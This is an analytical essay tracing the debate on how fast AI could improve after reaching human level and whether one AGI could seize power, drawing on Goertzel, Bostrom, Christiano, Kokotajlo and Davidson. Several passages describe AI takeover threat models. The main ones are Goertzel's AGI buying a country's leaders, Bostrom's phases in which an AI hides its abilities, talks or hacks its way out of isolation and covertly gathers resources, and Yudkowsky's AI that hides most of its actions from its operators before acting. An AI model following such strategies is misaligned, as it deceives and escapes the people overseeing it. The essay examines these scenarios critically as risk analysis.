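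In that later post, *Semihard Takeoff* (2014), Goertzel still thought an intelligence explosion was probable but a five-minute takeoff unlikely, partly because people watching the system would probably notice if it ordered a lot of hardware or used the network strangely. He expected an AGI to take a few years to go from slightly below human level to far above it, with various people and institutions involved throughout. The same commenter replied that big AI systems often run for months while their researchers go home at night, and that the people able to shut a system down might not want to.

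Goertzel also described how an AGI might use those years to gain power. It makes a fortune on the financial markets, buys off the leaders of a small country (his example is Azerbaijan), and pays people there to work for it while it improves its own intelligence. The country arms itself but attacks no one. Goertzel doubted that the United States would risk a world war to destroy a peaceful country just because it had gotten rich. The AGI could become vastly superhuman there.

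Hall thought that an AI would gain more from trade than from isolation. In Goertzel's story, an AI uses the profits of trade to take over, but it needs leaders who accept its money and a workforce that keeps it running, so the story doesn't support the claim that the first AGI would take over unaided. Goertzel also thought a merely human-level AGI would find a solo attempt too risky. He worried more about people with bad motives getting hold of early AGIs.

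### An AGI that turns up for work

Goertzel believed in an intelligence explosion more strongly than his timetable might suggest. He and Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, defended the idea in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), which became a chapter in the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*.

Loosemore and Goertzel's one absolute prerequisite for an intelligence explosion was that the AGI be able to understand its own design. A machine that could only do household chores would not count, because human researchers would still set the pace of research. They wrote that the explosion begins when a sufficiently qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". It must be able to compete with the best human minds, but they didn't require it to equal the entire team that built it.

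They used "explosion" to mean an increase in general intelligence of 100 to 1,000 times, mostly in speed of thought, and said that even a century-long climb would be an explosion of sorts. The first doubling might take two months if the AGI ran on ordinary computers, or five years if it needed a rare and expensive machine whose owners moved slowly. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If every doubling took as long as the first, the increase would take about 20 months in the first case and 50 years in the second. Only the 20-month increase would be anywhere near a fast takeoff.

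The futurist Anders Sandberg had asked an email list what would most limit the speed of such a process, and had suggested some possible limits. Loosemore and Goertzel replied to each suggestion and added one of their own.

| Possible bottleneck | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | Governments and companies would pour money into a working AGI |
| Slow experiments | More intelligence would find faster ways to do them |
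| Complexity of the software | The AGI could leave its software alone and design faster hardware |
| Shortage of hardware | This might slow the start, but costs would fall and copies would multiply |
| Bandwidth within and between machines | Research divides into separate pieces, and thought could get much faster before internal links became a limit |
| The speed of light | Brain signals are so slow that there is plenty of room for improvement |
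| A need for quantum computers | There is no evidence that the brain uses them, and building them would only cause a delay |

Their reply about experiments is less convincing than it looks. They argued that companies complain about scarce and expensive researchers, not slow experiments, and that it would be a strange coincidence if both limited science at once. But a well-run laboratory would produce this coincidence, because it keeps shifting money between scientists and equipment until an extra dollar does equal good spent on either. Both are then in short supply. If scientists suddenly cost nothing, the laboratory would make some quick progress and then have to wait for its equipment.

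The replies about hardware and brain signals also partly conflict. If people built a brain-like machine with signals as slow as a brain's, faster components might speed it up a thousandfold. But if the first AGI needs a supercomputer to think at human speed, it already uses fast silicon, so much of that speedup is no longer available. Better chips would help, but the AGI would have to wait for factories to make them, as Good's machine would.

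The professional futurist Peter Bishop objected to the prerequisite in a reply printed with Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter. He wrote that people do not understand how their own minds work and might build an AGI without finding out. If the AGI were a neural network, it would have no readable program that explained its judgments, and it might understand itself no better than its builders understood it. Bishop also thought AGIs would work in teams, as people do.

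He described today's large language models rather well. Yet people have improved them enormously without understanding them, by changing the training method and testing the result. An AGI could presumably improve itself by the same trial and error, without understanding how it works. But it would then depend heavily on the experiments that Loosemore and Goertzel hoped intelligence could speed up.

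Even if the explosion happened as they described, one machine would not necessarily end up in charge. They thought it unlikely that a lone inventor would build the first AGI, or that a team could keep such a long and difficult project secret. They expected governments to compete to build it first. In their scenario, the machines do more and more of the research while people supply the money and the hardware.

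### Wang's doubts about "smarter"

Pei Wang, who had been developing an AGI design called NARS since the 1980s, doubted the idea of a general rise in intelligence. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with too little knowledge and too few resources. Such a system can't work out in advance which changes to itself will be improvements. It has to learn from experience, which takes time, and it can draw the wrong conclusions.

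NARS starts with fixed rules of reasoning and acquires its beliefs and skills from experience. It can get much better at a task without any change in its basic ability to learn. On this view, progress comes both from the human designers, who provide the learning mechanism, and from the machine, which uses it to learn. Nothing in this arrangement obviously makes the learning mechanism itself improve faster and faster.

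Wang, Kai Liu and Quinn Dougherty later set out their doubts in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018). They argued that an AGI would not be better than a person at every task, because it would have neither a human body nor human experience. But a machine that was much better than people at research, persuasion and computer security might be dangerous even if it was not better at everything. They also thought that building an AGI would require a reasonably good understanding of intelligence in general, so its behaviour would be understandable in principle. The success of language models has weakened that argument.

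### Small polls and the human team

Hall, Goertzel, Loosemore and Wang each had a design or theory to defend, so the views of a wider group are useful. For *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011), Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference when AI would reach four milestones: passing a third-grade school test, passing the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation), doing Nobel-quality science, and becoming superhuman. The median respondent gave AI even odds of passing the school test by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-quality science by 2045.

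The respondents disagreed about the order of the milestones, although they did not expect superhuman AI to come before the others. The survey had no question about whether an AGI or its builders would do the work of getting from one milestone to the next. But when asked to imagine an enormous increase in funding, most respondents moved their dates by only a few years. If that much more money for human researchers would hardly speed up AI, adding many machine researchers might not speed it up much either. However, money is not the same as talent, and respondents were especially sceptical of spending all the money on one approach. Loosemore and Goertzel themselves called the sample "admittedly biased".

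In 2011 and 2012, the blogger Alexander Kruel sent written questions to AI researchers and people in related fields, and published answers from 37 of them. He asked how likely a human-level AGI was to modify itself into something massively superhuman within hours, days, or five years. The wording changed between rounds. One version specified professional human ability in science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and another specified a machine that ran at human speed and had a very fast internet connection. Some people gave probabilities, while others rejected the question or answered in words, so an average would mean little.

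Two of the answers show how far apart the respondents were. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, called the probability high for the next few decades and pointed to his own research, including the "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, thought "the team of humans who understand how it works" would more likely take a human-level AGI well beyond human ability, and the machine would be likely to improve itself only after that. He didn't know how fast this would go. He said it could be very fast, or it could be impossible because even the best algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from extra computing power.

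Legg disagrees with Loosemore and Goertzel less than it seems, because the two views start from different machines. A system that is human-level on average could be excellent at law and poor at AI research, and Loosemore and Goertzel would not yet call it the first AGI. Human researchers would have to improve it until it could do their jobs.

### One researcher or a thousand

Suppose the machine can do AI research as well as one good member of the team that built it. If the team has 50 people, the machine adds 2% to the workforce, and the humans remain far more important. This is the simplest argument that the human team would drive progress. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes the physicist David Deutsch making a similar point on a larger scale. The world already has billions of humans, so he saw no reason to single out AI. The reply on the same page is that digital minds have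 advantages in speed, copying and coordination.

If the AI improved only in speed, the takeoff would be gradual, and the human team would have years to respond. Hall's figures imply that the same AI, on hardware of the same cost, would run about twice as fast each year and 1,000 times as fast after ten. A machine that started out doing the work of one researcher would match the team of 50 in less than six years. In Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement*, Hall reports that the economics session at the 2009 AGI workshop reached much the same conclusion, that the cost of what a human-level AI does would begin to fall as fast as the cost of computing.

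In *What about the Singularity?*, the AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers imagines a human-level AI with a much larger initial speed advantage. It runs a million times faster than a person and has the laboratory to itself for a 72-hour weekend, which gives it more than 8,200 years of thinking time. Kuipers jokes that it would probably go insane from boredom. It would also have to spend most of those years without new experimental results, because a test that takes a day would feel to it like more than 2,700 years.

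Copying matters most. Training a skilled human researcher takes decades, but anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained machine. If the company can run 1,000 copies on the first day, they outnumber the 50 humans by 20 to one. Hall assumed that a single human-level AI would fill a supercomputer, so a thousand copies seemed a distant prospect. But training a large language model takes vastly more computation than running it, so the chips that trained it can run a great many copies as soon as training ends.

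A thousand copies may still do much less than a thousand different researchers. Hall thought science progressed because different people have different biases, and copies of one machine begin with the same ones. If the machine has a mistaken idea about how learning works, every copy has it. Their owners can give them different training and problems, which should help. Running the copies also uses chips that their experiments need, so a company that uses all its hardware to run researchers has none left to test their ideas.

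The claim that the human team would do most of the work is therefore plausible if the machine is slow, expensive or mediocre at research. Once the machine can do the whole job and copies are cheap, it is hard to see how 50 people could contribute as much as the machines, except through work the machines can't or aren't allowed to do. The people would still decide how many copies to run and what they can access. This is a reason to expect machines to do research unaided some time before they could seize anything.

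### Two years or thirty

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, which they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked respondents to assume that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

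| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The AGI researchers were the most confident that superintelligence would follow within 30 years, but their median probability that it would follow within two years was only 15%. A takeoff within days or months would also fall within two years, so anyone who gives 15% to the longer period can't consistently give more to the shorter one. So even the group most committed to building AGI mostly did not expect a fast takeoff from that starting point.

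The starting point is low, though. A machine that matches a typical person in most professions might be no use in an AI laboratory, and the two years would have to include making it a good researcher. Someone who expected a very fast takeoff after that could still give a low probability. Müller and Bostrom also didn't ask who would make the improvements, so a 90% chance within 30 years is as consistent with steady work by human teams as with a machine that improves itself.

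The combined figures depend heavily on who replied. AGI conference participants, who presumably take AGI more seriously than most of their colleagues, supplied 42% of the answers. Only about one in ten of the Greek association's members answered. The most-cited authors come closest to representing the leaders of the field, but only 29 of them took part, and those who thought the subject silly had little reason to reply.

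## 2014 to 2019: Bostrom's single winner and the case for gradual takeoff

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the fullest version of the argument that one machine could end up ruling the world. Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence, and whether more than one project would still be competing by then. He did not try to predict when someone would build an AGI.

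### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom modelled takeoff with one equation, which Katja Grace set out for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 6* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a laboratory doubles its staff with equally good researchers, it doubles the optimisation power. But if the remaining ideas are twice as hard to find, recalcitrance also doubles, and progress is no faster than before.

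At first, people do nearly all the work of improving an AI system. The system does more of this work as it gets better at AI research, and Bostrom calls the point at which it drives most of its own improvement the "crossover". It could do research unaided only some time after that. Grace noticed that this makes it harder for one project to pull ahead early. Until the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so others are probably improving about as fast.

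The equation gives very different futures depending on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose the system has passed the crossover and does all its own research, so its optimisation power equals its intelligence, I. We can choose units so that I starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 a year.

If recalcitrance stays constant, the equation is dI/dt = I, and the solution is I = e^t, with t in years. Intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling about every 8.3 months.

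If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, halves each time intelligence doubles, the equation becomes dI/dt = I². This is because a more intelligent system puts in more effort and also gets more from each unit of effort. The solution is I = 1/(1 − t). The first doubling takes six months, the second takes three, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first year.

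| Time since the start | Intelligence, constant recalcitrance | Intelligence, falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 3 months | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 months | 2.1 | 4 |
| 10.5 months | 2.4 | 8 |
| 12 months | 2.7 | no finite value |
| 24 months | 7.4 | no finite value |

After three months an observer could hardly tell the two systems apart, so early measurements may not show which future is coming. The equation no longer applies where the value is missing, because a real system would run out of chips, electricity or possible improvements before it became infinitely intelligent.

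Recalcitrance could fall less steeply than this and still produce a runaway. In terms of the returns to research effort, r, constant recalcitrance corresponds to r = 1, and any r above 1 gives growth without limit in a finite time. With r = 2, growth would reach that point in two years from the same start. The falling case in the table is more favorable to a runaway than any finite r, because every doubling takes the same amount of research, however many easy improvements the system has already used up.

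A bigger difficulty is that nobody has a unit of intelligence, and the shape of the curve depends on the unit. If a program's score doubles every year, for example, the score grows explosively but its logarithm rises in a straight line. The equation therefore helps organise the argument, but nobody can use it to show that an explosion will happen without first replacing "intelligence" with something measurable and finding out how recalcitrance behaves.

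### Reasons to expect little resistance

Bostrom thought a machine near human level might be easy to improve (have low "recalcitrance"), even if AI had been hard to improve for decades. The programmers might be missing a single insight, and once they found it, the system might jump from well below human level to well above it. Far more computing power might already exist than the first AGI needs, a "hardware overhang" that would let it expand at once. There might also be a "content overhang", in which a machine that has just learned to read with understanding quickly reads the whole internet.

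In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one commenter asked why a machine that could read so fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Language models have proved the commenter right, since they were trained on much of the public internet long before they could do the work of a good researcher. The first AGI would therefore not get a new boost from reading it. The argument from hardware overhang has held up better, because the chips that train a large model can run many copies of it afterwards.

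The same discussion raised a doubt about the other half of the equation. A promising AI project would surely attract money and talent, but promising projects do so all the time, and none comes to rival the rest of the world in the useful work it does. Bostrom's reason for expecting the effort to grow on that scale was self-improvement, which the argument was supposed to establish.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind Bostrom's argument and others like it have too little support. One of his reasons is that ideas tend to get harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which in Bostrom's terms is a steep rise in recalcitrance. The doublings continued because the chip industry kept hiring more researchers. An AI project could run more copies of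 its system instead, but it would need the hardware to run them on.

### Why speed would favour one winner

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last and what people could do in the time.

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Train experts, sign treaties, test safeguards and replace the ones that fail |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond, but without much time to find out whether the response is a good one |
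| Fast | Minutes to days | Rely on whatever preparations they have already made |

In a fast takeoff, Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence*, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." He classed a takeoff of two months as only moderate, though most governments would struggle to respond usefully in that time. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *Superintelligence review* that Bostrom allowed that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded" but wanted readers to take the faster ones seriously.

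Bostrom's case for a single winner compares the length of the takeoff with the leader's head start over the next project. If the next project is three months behind, a three-day takeoff gives the leader a superintelligence before its rival's takeoff begins, whereas in a ten-year takeoff the two projects go through nearly all of it together. *The polarity problem* makes the same comparison, between how quickly the first power-seeking AGI gains power and how soon another one appears. Bostrom looked at earlier races for strategic technologies, such as nuclear weapons and satellites, and concluded that the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. He therefore expected one winner from a fast takeoff and several from a slow one, and thought a moderate takeoff could go either way.

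He also gave an organisational reason. A growing human conspiracy must recruit people with their own ambitions and consciences, and some of them will talk. An AI that expands by copying itself might avoid this problem, provided the copies share its goals.

The first to gain a powerful technology may not use it to take over the world. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not conquer the Soviet Union. Bostrom thought human leaders hold back partly because they fear losing what they have and gain little from more power, and that an AI might not share these reasons. But it is also uncertain that the United States could have conquered the Soviet Union, so even a nuclear monopoly may not be a decisive strategic advantage. A member of Grace's reading group argued that a ruthless early attack might have given the United States control of the world. Another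 replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a great deal of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

### Six superpowers and four phases

Bostrom listed six skills that would matter most for taking power. He called a skill a "superpower" if the system was far better at it than the rest of civilisation put together. The right-hand column below shows where each skill still depends on people, and is not part of his list.

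| Superpower | What the system could do with it | Where it needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent | They supply its chips and electricity |
| Strategising | Plan far ahead and outwit opponents | Only to carry out the plans |
| Social manipulation | Persuade its keepers to release it, or governments to adopt a policy | It works only through people |
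| Hacking | Take over computers, money and infrastructure | They keep the machines running and can unplug them |
| Technology research | Design weapons and surveillance systems | They build the designs, until robots can |
| Economic productivity | Earn money and buy what it needs | They are its customers and suppliers |

He thought a system with the first of these could acquire the others by making itself clever enough. That is reasonable for hacking, where a machine can practise on copies of real software. It is more doubtful for social manipulation, since a machine would have to learn how particular generals and ministers react, and a failed attempt might expose it.

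His takeover story has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that needs their help for most of its improvement. In the recursive self-improvement phase, it becomes better than the researchers at designing AI, and an intelligence explosion gives it the remaining superpowers. In the covert preparation phase, it works out a plan and hides its abilities. If its makers have cut it off from the outside world, it talks them into giving it access or hacks its way out, then quietly gathers money and computing power. The overt implementation phase begins when it is too strong to need secrecy. It might attack humans directly, for instance with tiny weapons it has secretly made and spread around the world, or it might take over political and financial systems.

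People do almost everything in the first phase. In the second, the machine does the research unaided, but the company still pays for the power. In the third, the machine depends on people it has deceived, like the man who mixes the chemicals in Yudkowsky's story. However long the preparation takes, the plan has to survive any of them becoming suspicious.

The machine can do without people in the fourth phase only because Bostrom assumed that it had by then invented equipment that could build more of itself. Without such equipment, a machine that killed or alienated the people who run the power stations would soon lose its electricity. It would first have to build a large workforce of robots, which is hard to do covertly, or keep millions of people working under its orders. The takeover would then look more like a conquest or a coup than like Bostrom's sudden strike.

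### Taking over at human level

A takeover might not require an intelligence explosion. Tomasik suggested in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that a human-level AI could take over by spreading copies of itself. If so, the doubts about recalcitrance would no longer matter much, because thousands of machines no smarter than a person could do what Bostrom thought required a superintelligence.

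The copies would have to take over the world with ordinary abilities, though. Criminal gangs and intelligence agencies also employ thousands of clever people who break into computers, and none of them has managed it. Unlike gang members, the copies could work without sleep and perhaps trust each other completely. But they would need stolen or rented hardware to run on, and every extra computer would increase the chance that someone notices.

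Tomasik thought a gradual takeoff was more likely, with AI spreading through society instead of staying with one team. A friend had persuaded him that computing power severely limits human-level minds. He added that nearly all AI innovations had come in tiny steps and that, in his experience, data mattered more than algorithms. He expected even a secret government project to add abilities in small steps.

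He still thought that a single ruler was plausible in the long run. A human king can never be sure of his guards, but a computer can reprogram its servants to want to obey, so a machine that gained central authority would be unlikely to lose it to a rebellion. On this view, several AI systems might balance each other for a while, until one won or they merged their interests in a lasting agreement. Neither outcome would require the first AGI to win.

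### Chollet and the brain in an octopus

In 2017, François Chollet, a Google researcher who had written the widely used AI library Keras, questioned whether a single machine could make itself vastly more intelligent. In his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence does not exist apart from a body, an environment and a culture. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long, because much of how it works is suited to human life. He also pointed out that most people with extraordinarily high IQ scores do nothing extraordinary, which suggested to him that circumstances limit what people achieve more than their brains do.

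He argued next that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. No individual has designed a mind better than their own. He thought that if people ever did so, it would take a civilisation many generations, and he saw no reason to think that one machine could do alone what billions of brains had done together. He also pointed out that science already improves its own tools, yet on his reading it was progressing at a roughly steady pace despite enormous gains in people and equipment.

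Yudkowsky published a reply that December. He argued that brains plainly matter, because chimpanzees live on the same planet as people and no upbringing turns a chimpanzee into an engineer. He added that the human brain evolved for life on the savannah, yet people have used it to reach the moon.

Chollet's argument is strong against the idea of a single brilliant machine working in isolation, but weaker against the machines that exist now, which learn from the written record of the civilisation he described, can use its software, and can run as thousands of copies. His point about science also doesn't settle how fast automated research would go, because whether progress is "steady" depends on how one scores discoveries, and chip performance grew exponentially over the same decades.

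The argument applies more strongly to seizing power than to AI research. AI research mostly needs computers, which a machine in a data centre already has. To govern a country, the machine would need institutions to obey it, and it would need to know how they behave under threat. Nobody has written that knowledge down in full, so the machine could learn it only by acting in the world, where people can respond.

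### A slightly worse machine comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) accepted that AI would eventually bring explosive growth and argued about what would happen just before it. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he expected this to happen.

World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown over such a period. So even Christiano's slow takeoff would be fast in the everyday sense. AI would have a huge effect on the world earlier, before the machines reach their full power, and the whole process would then last only a few years.

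His main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly less intelligent. That machine would be almost as useful for economic growth and military strength. By the time the best machine arrives, the world will have changed beyond recognition, and its rivals will be not much weaker than it is. This is an argument against the claim that one project gets clearly ahead. It also applies to self-improvement, since a machine that is mediocre at AI research would arrive before a brilliant one and would already have made the easiest improvements.

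Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a sudden jump in AI ability was the gap between chimpanzees and people. Christiano answered that evolution selected for survival and offspring rather than usefulness. The ability to do science appeared as a side effect, so it could improve suddenly. AI developers, he argued, try to make useful machines at every stage, and progress tends to be smooth on whatever people are working to improve.

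Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021. Yudkowsky agreed that there would be slightly worse machines but denied that their effects would be only slightly smaller. He argued that AlphaGo added only a little new technology to earlier AI, yet its results at Go broke the trend, and that nobody can point to a company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and now has a tenth of its value. In his most relevant example, a machine that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has every reason to behave well and wait, while one that can hide everything can act, so a small difference in ability leads to a very large difference in behaviour.

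He also expected AI's economic effects to come late, because regulation and people's reluctance slow the adoption of useful machines. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day gets it to patients hardly any sooner if the trials take as long as before. In his main scenario, world output follows its existing trend until a superintelligence kills everyone.

Christiano's reasoning works well for economic output, because thousands of firms will pay for a machine that does 95% of a job. Yudkowsky is more persuasive about a coup, because a machine whose plan gets 95% of the way may be switched off. But his example leaves out the operators' defences. If slightly worse machines are widespread, the operators have them too, and can use them to look for the deception that the newest machine is attempting. The danger is greatest when one laboratory keeps its best systems to itself and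 relies on older ones, or on people, to watch them.

### What economic history can and can't test

Historians can apply Christiano's test to the past. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this test, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. However, estimates of output in 4000 BC are little better than guesses, and there have been so few great accelerations that two exceptions matter.

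AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also considered technology in general, measuring each jump by the years of ordinary progress it replaced. Large jumps were very rare, and the group found no convincing argument that AGI would be more likely than other technologies to produce one. This is a reason to demand good evidence before predicting a sudden leap, but it can't rule one out, since few earlier technologies could work on their own improvement.

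The test can also give a misleading answer. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains that if the AI part of the economy starts small, it may barely affect total output until just before it dominates. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and doubles every six months, while everything else grows by 3% a year. If output starts at 100, it reaches 106 after one year, 121 after two, 172 after three and 367 after four. Output has doubled after about 3.2 years, but by then the first doubling within one year has already begun. If the test requires the four-year period to end before the one-year period starts, this counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI grew at a constant rate without a sudden breakthrough.

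If a superintelligence doubled world output within the year 2030, Christiano's test would count the takeoff as slow only if output had already doubled between about 2026 and 2030. There is no sign of that yet. People who expect superintelligence that soon should therefore give more weight to a takeoff that is fast by this measure, or question whether output is the right thing to measure.

In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, Christiano suggested an alternative that would give earlier warning. In a slow takeoff, general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. AI companies still earn far less than that. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, and the chance of the more extreme world Yudkowsky imagined at 10% to 20%.

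A gradual takeoff would remove most of the reason to think the first AGI special, though AI could still do harm. In a comment on the reading group's discussion, Christiano had agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would probably give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if research ability suddenly became far more valuable than everything else. If the change were slower, he expected governments to seize a dominant company's assets before it could seize theirs.

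### Kokotajlo's case for a winner without a sudden leap

In 2019 Kokotajlo, who later led work on the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted Christiano's gradual takeoff for the sake of argument. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project or one AI would become able to take over.

He first cited the history of war, arguing that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology has often been enough to beat the whole world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that Germany's forces of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. A commenter objected that those forces depended on trade and supplies that did not exist in 1910, so the army would soon have stalled. An AI company that relies on chips from one country and electricity from another is also vulnerable to losing its supplies.

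Kokotajlo got his range of 0.3 to 3 years by scaling those 30 years to the pace of a gradual takeoff. He thought a company could plausibly keep such a lead, because leaks and espionage would not speed up along with research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its own bomb. A company could also afford to keep its discoveries secret and sell nothing for a while, as DeepMind had lost large sums for years with its parent company's support.

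Christiano doubted that secrecy would help a project, for much the same reason that Hall had expected a lone machine to trade. If AI were already transforming the economy, projects that sold their products would grow too fast for a secretive one to keep up. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could solve the problem by taxing the whole AI industry and spending the money on a secret project. That might work, but the project would then have a state's support, and the result would be an AI takeover only if the state lost control of the machine.

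Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument, because a lead in time shrinks when shared discoveries speed everyone up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he estimated that for a project responsible for only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He concluded that a single winner becomes less likely the more widely AI progress is spread.

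He did not give up the idea altogether. He thought it would probably be enough for one corporation to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff that lasted several years. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he did not think a company could.

### How far ahead the leaders are now

Measured leads in AI have been short. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had no clear equal for about a year. In September 2024 OpenAI showed the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model. Since then, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another.

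The research group Epoch AI has estimated the gaps by combining many benchmarks. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind.

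The American lead over China would fall within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, but the lead of one American company over the next would usually be shorter than 0.3 years, which is a little under four months. The 0.3-year figure was for a world that changes 100 times as fast as it did during the Industrial Revolution. If the world changes only ten times as fast, he thought a project would need a lead of about three years, and nobody has a lead close to that.

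Like the six-month lead in the earlier example, a seven-month lead would shrink or grow during a takeoff depending on whether competitors share the cause of the speed-up. If published methods make everyone ten times faster, the lead shrinks to three weeks. If the leader's secret machines cause the speed-up, and the follower needs seven months to reach the same point, the leader will by then have made progress that would have taken almost six years at the old rate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the belief that the gap can only grow. That belief assumes that the machines stay secret.

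The measured gaps may also be too large or too small. They compare released models, and a company may have a much better one that it uses only for its own research. A follower can seem closer than it is by preparing its model for the benchmarks. It can also actually catch up by training on the leader's answers or stealing its weights. Keeping a model secret would protect it against the first but not the second.

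Much of the recent discussion is about states. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces how Bostrom's term for a single project's power came to be used in an argument about superpowers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has made a similar case for the United States. A country can combine its companies' research, restrict chip exports and defend its data centres, so it is more likely to keep a lead than any one company. But that advantage belongs to a government with an army and millions of willing citizens, not to an AI acting unaided.

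Bostrom's comparison between the length of the takeoff and the leading project's head start still applies to a single machine. If the next company is three months behind, the first AGI has to get from human level to an unbeatable position in about three months, and before its owner sells access to it or a rival steals it. A two-year takeoff would give several companies, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, time to reach the same stage.

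## 2023 to 2026: Models of AI research done by machines instead of people

From 2023, researchers tried to estimate how long a takeoff would last using equations that economists had developed to explain growth. These equations describe how research effort turns into better technology, and what happens to output when machines replace workers. They use quantities that people can at least try to measure, such as the number of researchers and the amount of computing a lab needs to train a model to a given standard, so they don't need a unit of intelligence.

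### From 20% to 100% of cognitive work

Tom Davidson built the most detailed of the early models in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model's central quantity is *effective compute*, the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the quality of the software. If better algorithms let a lab get the same result from a tenth of the operations, each operation counts as ten. Effective compute grows when a lab spends more on training, chips do more operations per dollar, or the software improves.

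Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could do it profitably within a year if they made it a priority. His takeoff therefore ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. His best guess was that training the AI at the end would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the AI at the start, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

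He acknowledged that the evidence for that guess is weak. The training run for OpenAI's GPT-3 was about 300 times as large as the one for GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies a factor of about 100,000. Extrapolating a very long way from the relation between human brain size and IQ suggested a factor of only about 100.

Davidson then estimated how quickly effective compute would grow. With rising investment and no help from AI, a simple calculation gave eight years to cross the 10,000-fold gap, and a fuller model with more bottlenecks gave 12. When he let AI do part of the research and raise the output that pays for it, the time fell to five years. He also ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he found plausible. The median time to cross the gap was about three years, and 80% of the runs gave between ten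 months and 12.5 years.

These lengths depend heavily on how much computing AGI needs. Davidson's median assumption was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, at a time when the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24. If AGI needs much less, the gap is probably smaller, because it can't exceed the distance from existing systems to AGI. Labs could also cross it faster, since they would start with a small share of the world's chips and could quickly take more. With a gap of 100 instead of 10,000, the simple calculation gives two or three years even if AI does none of the research. On this model, anyone who expects AGI soon should also expect a fairly fast takeoff.

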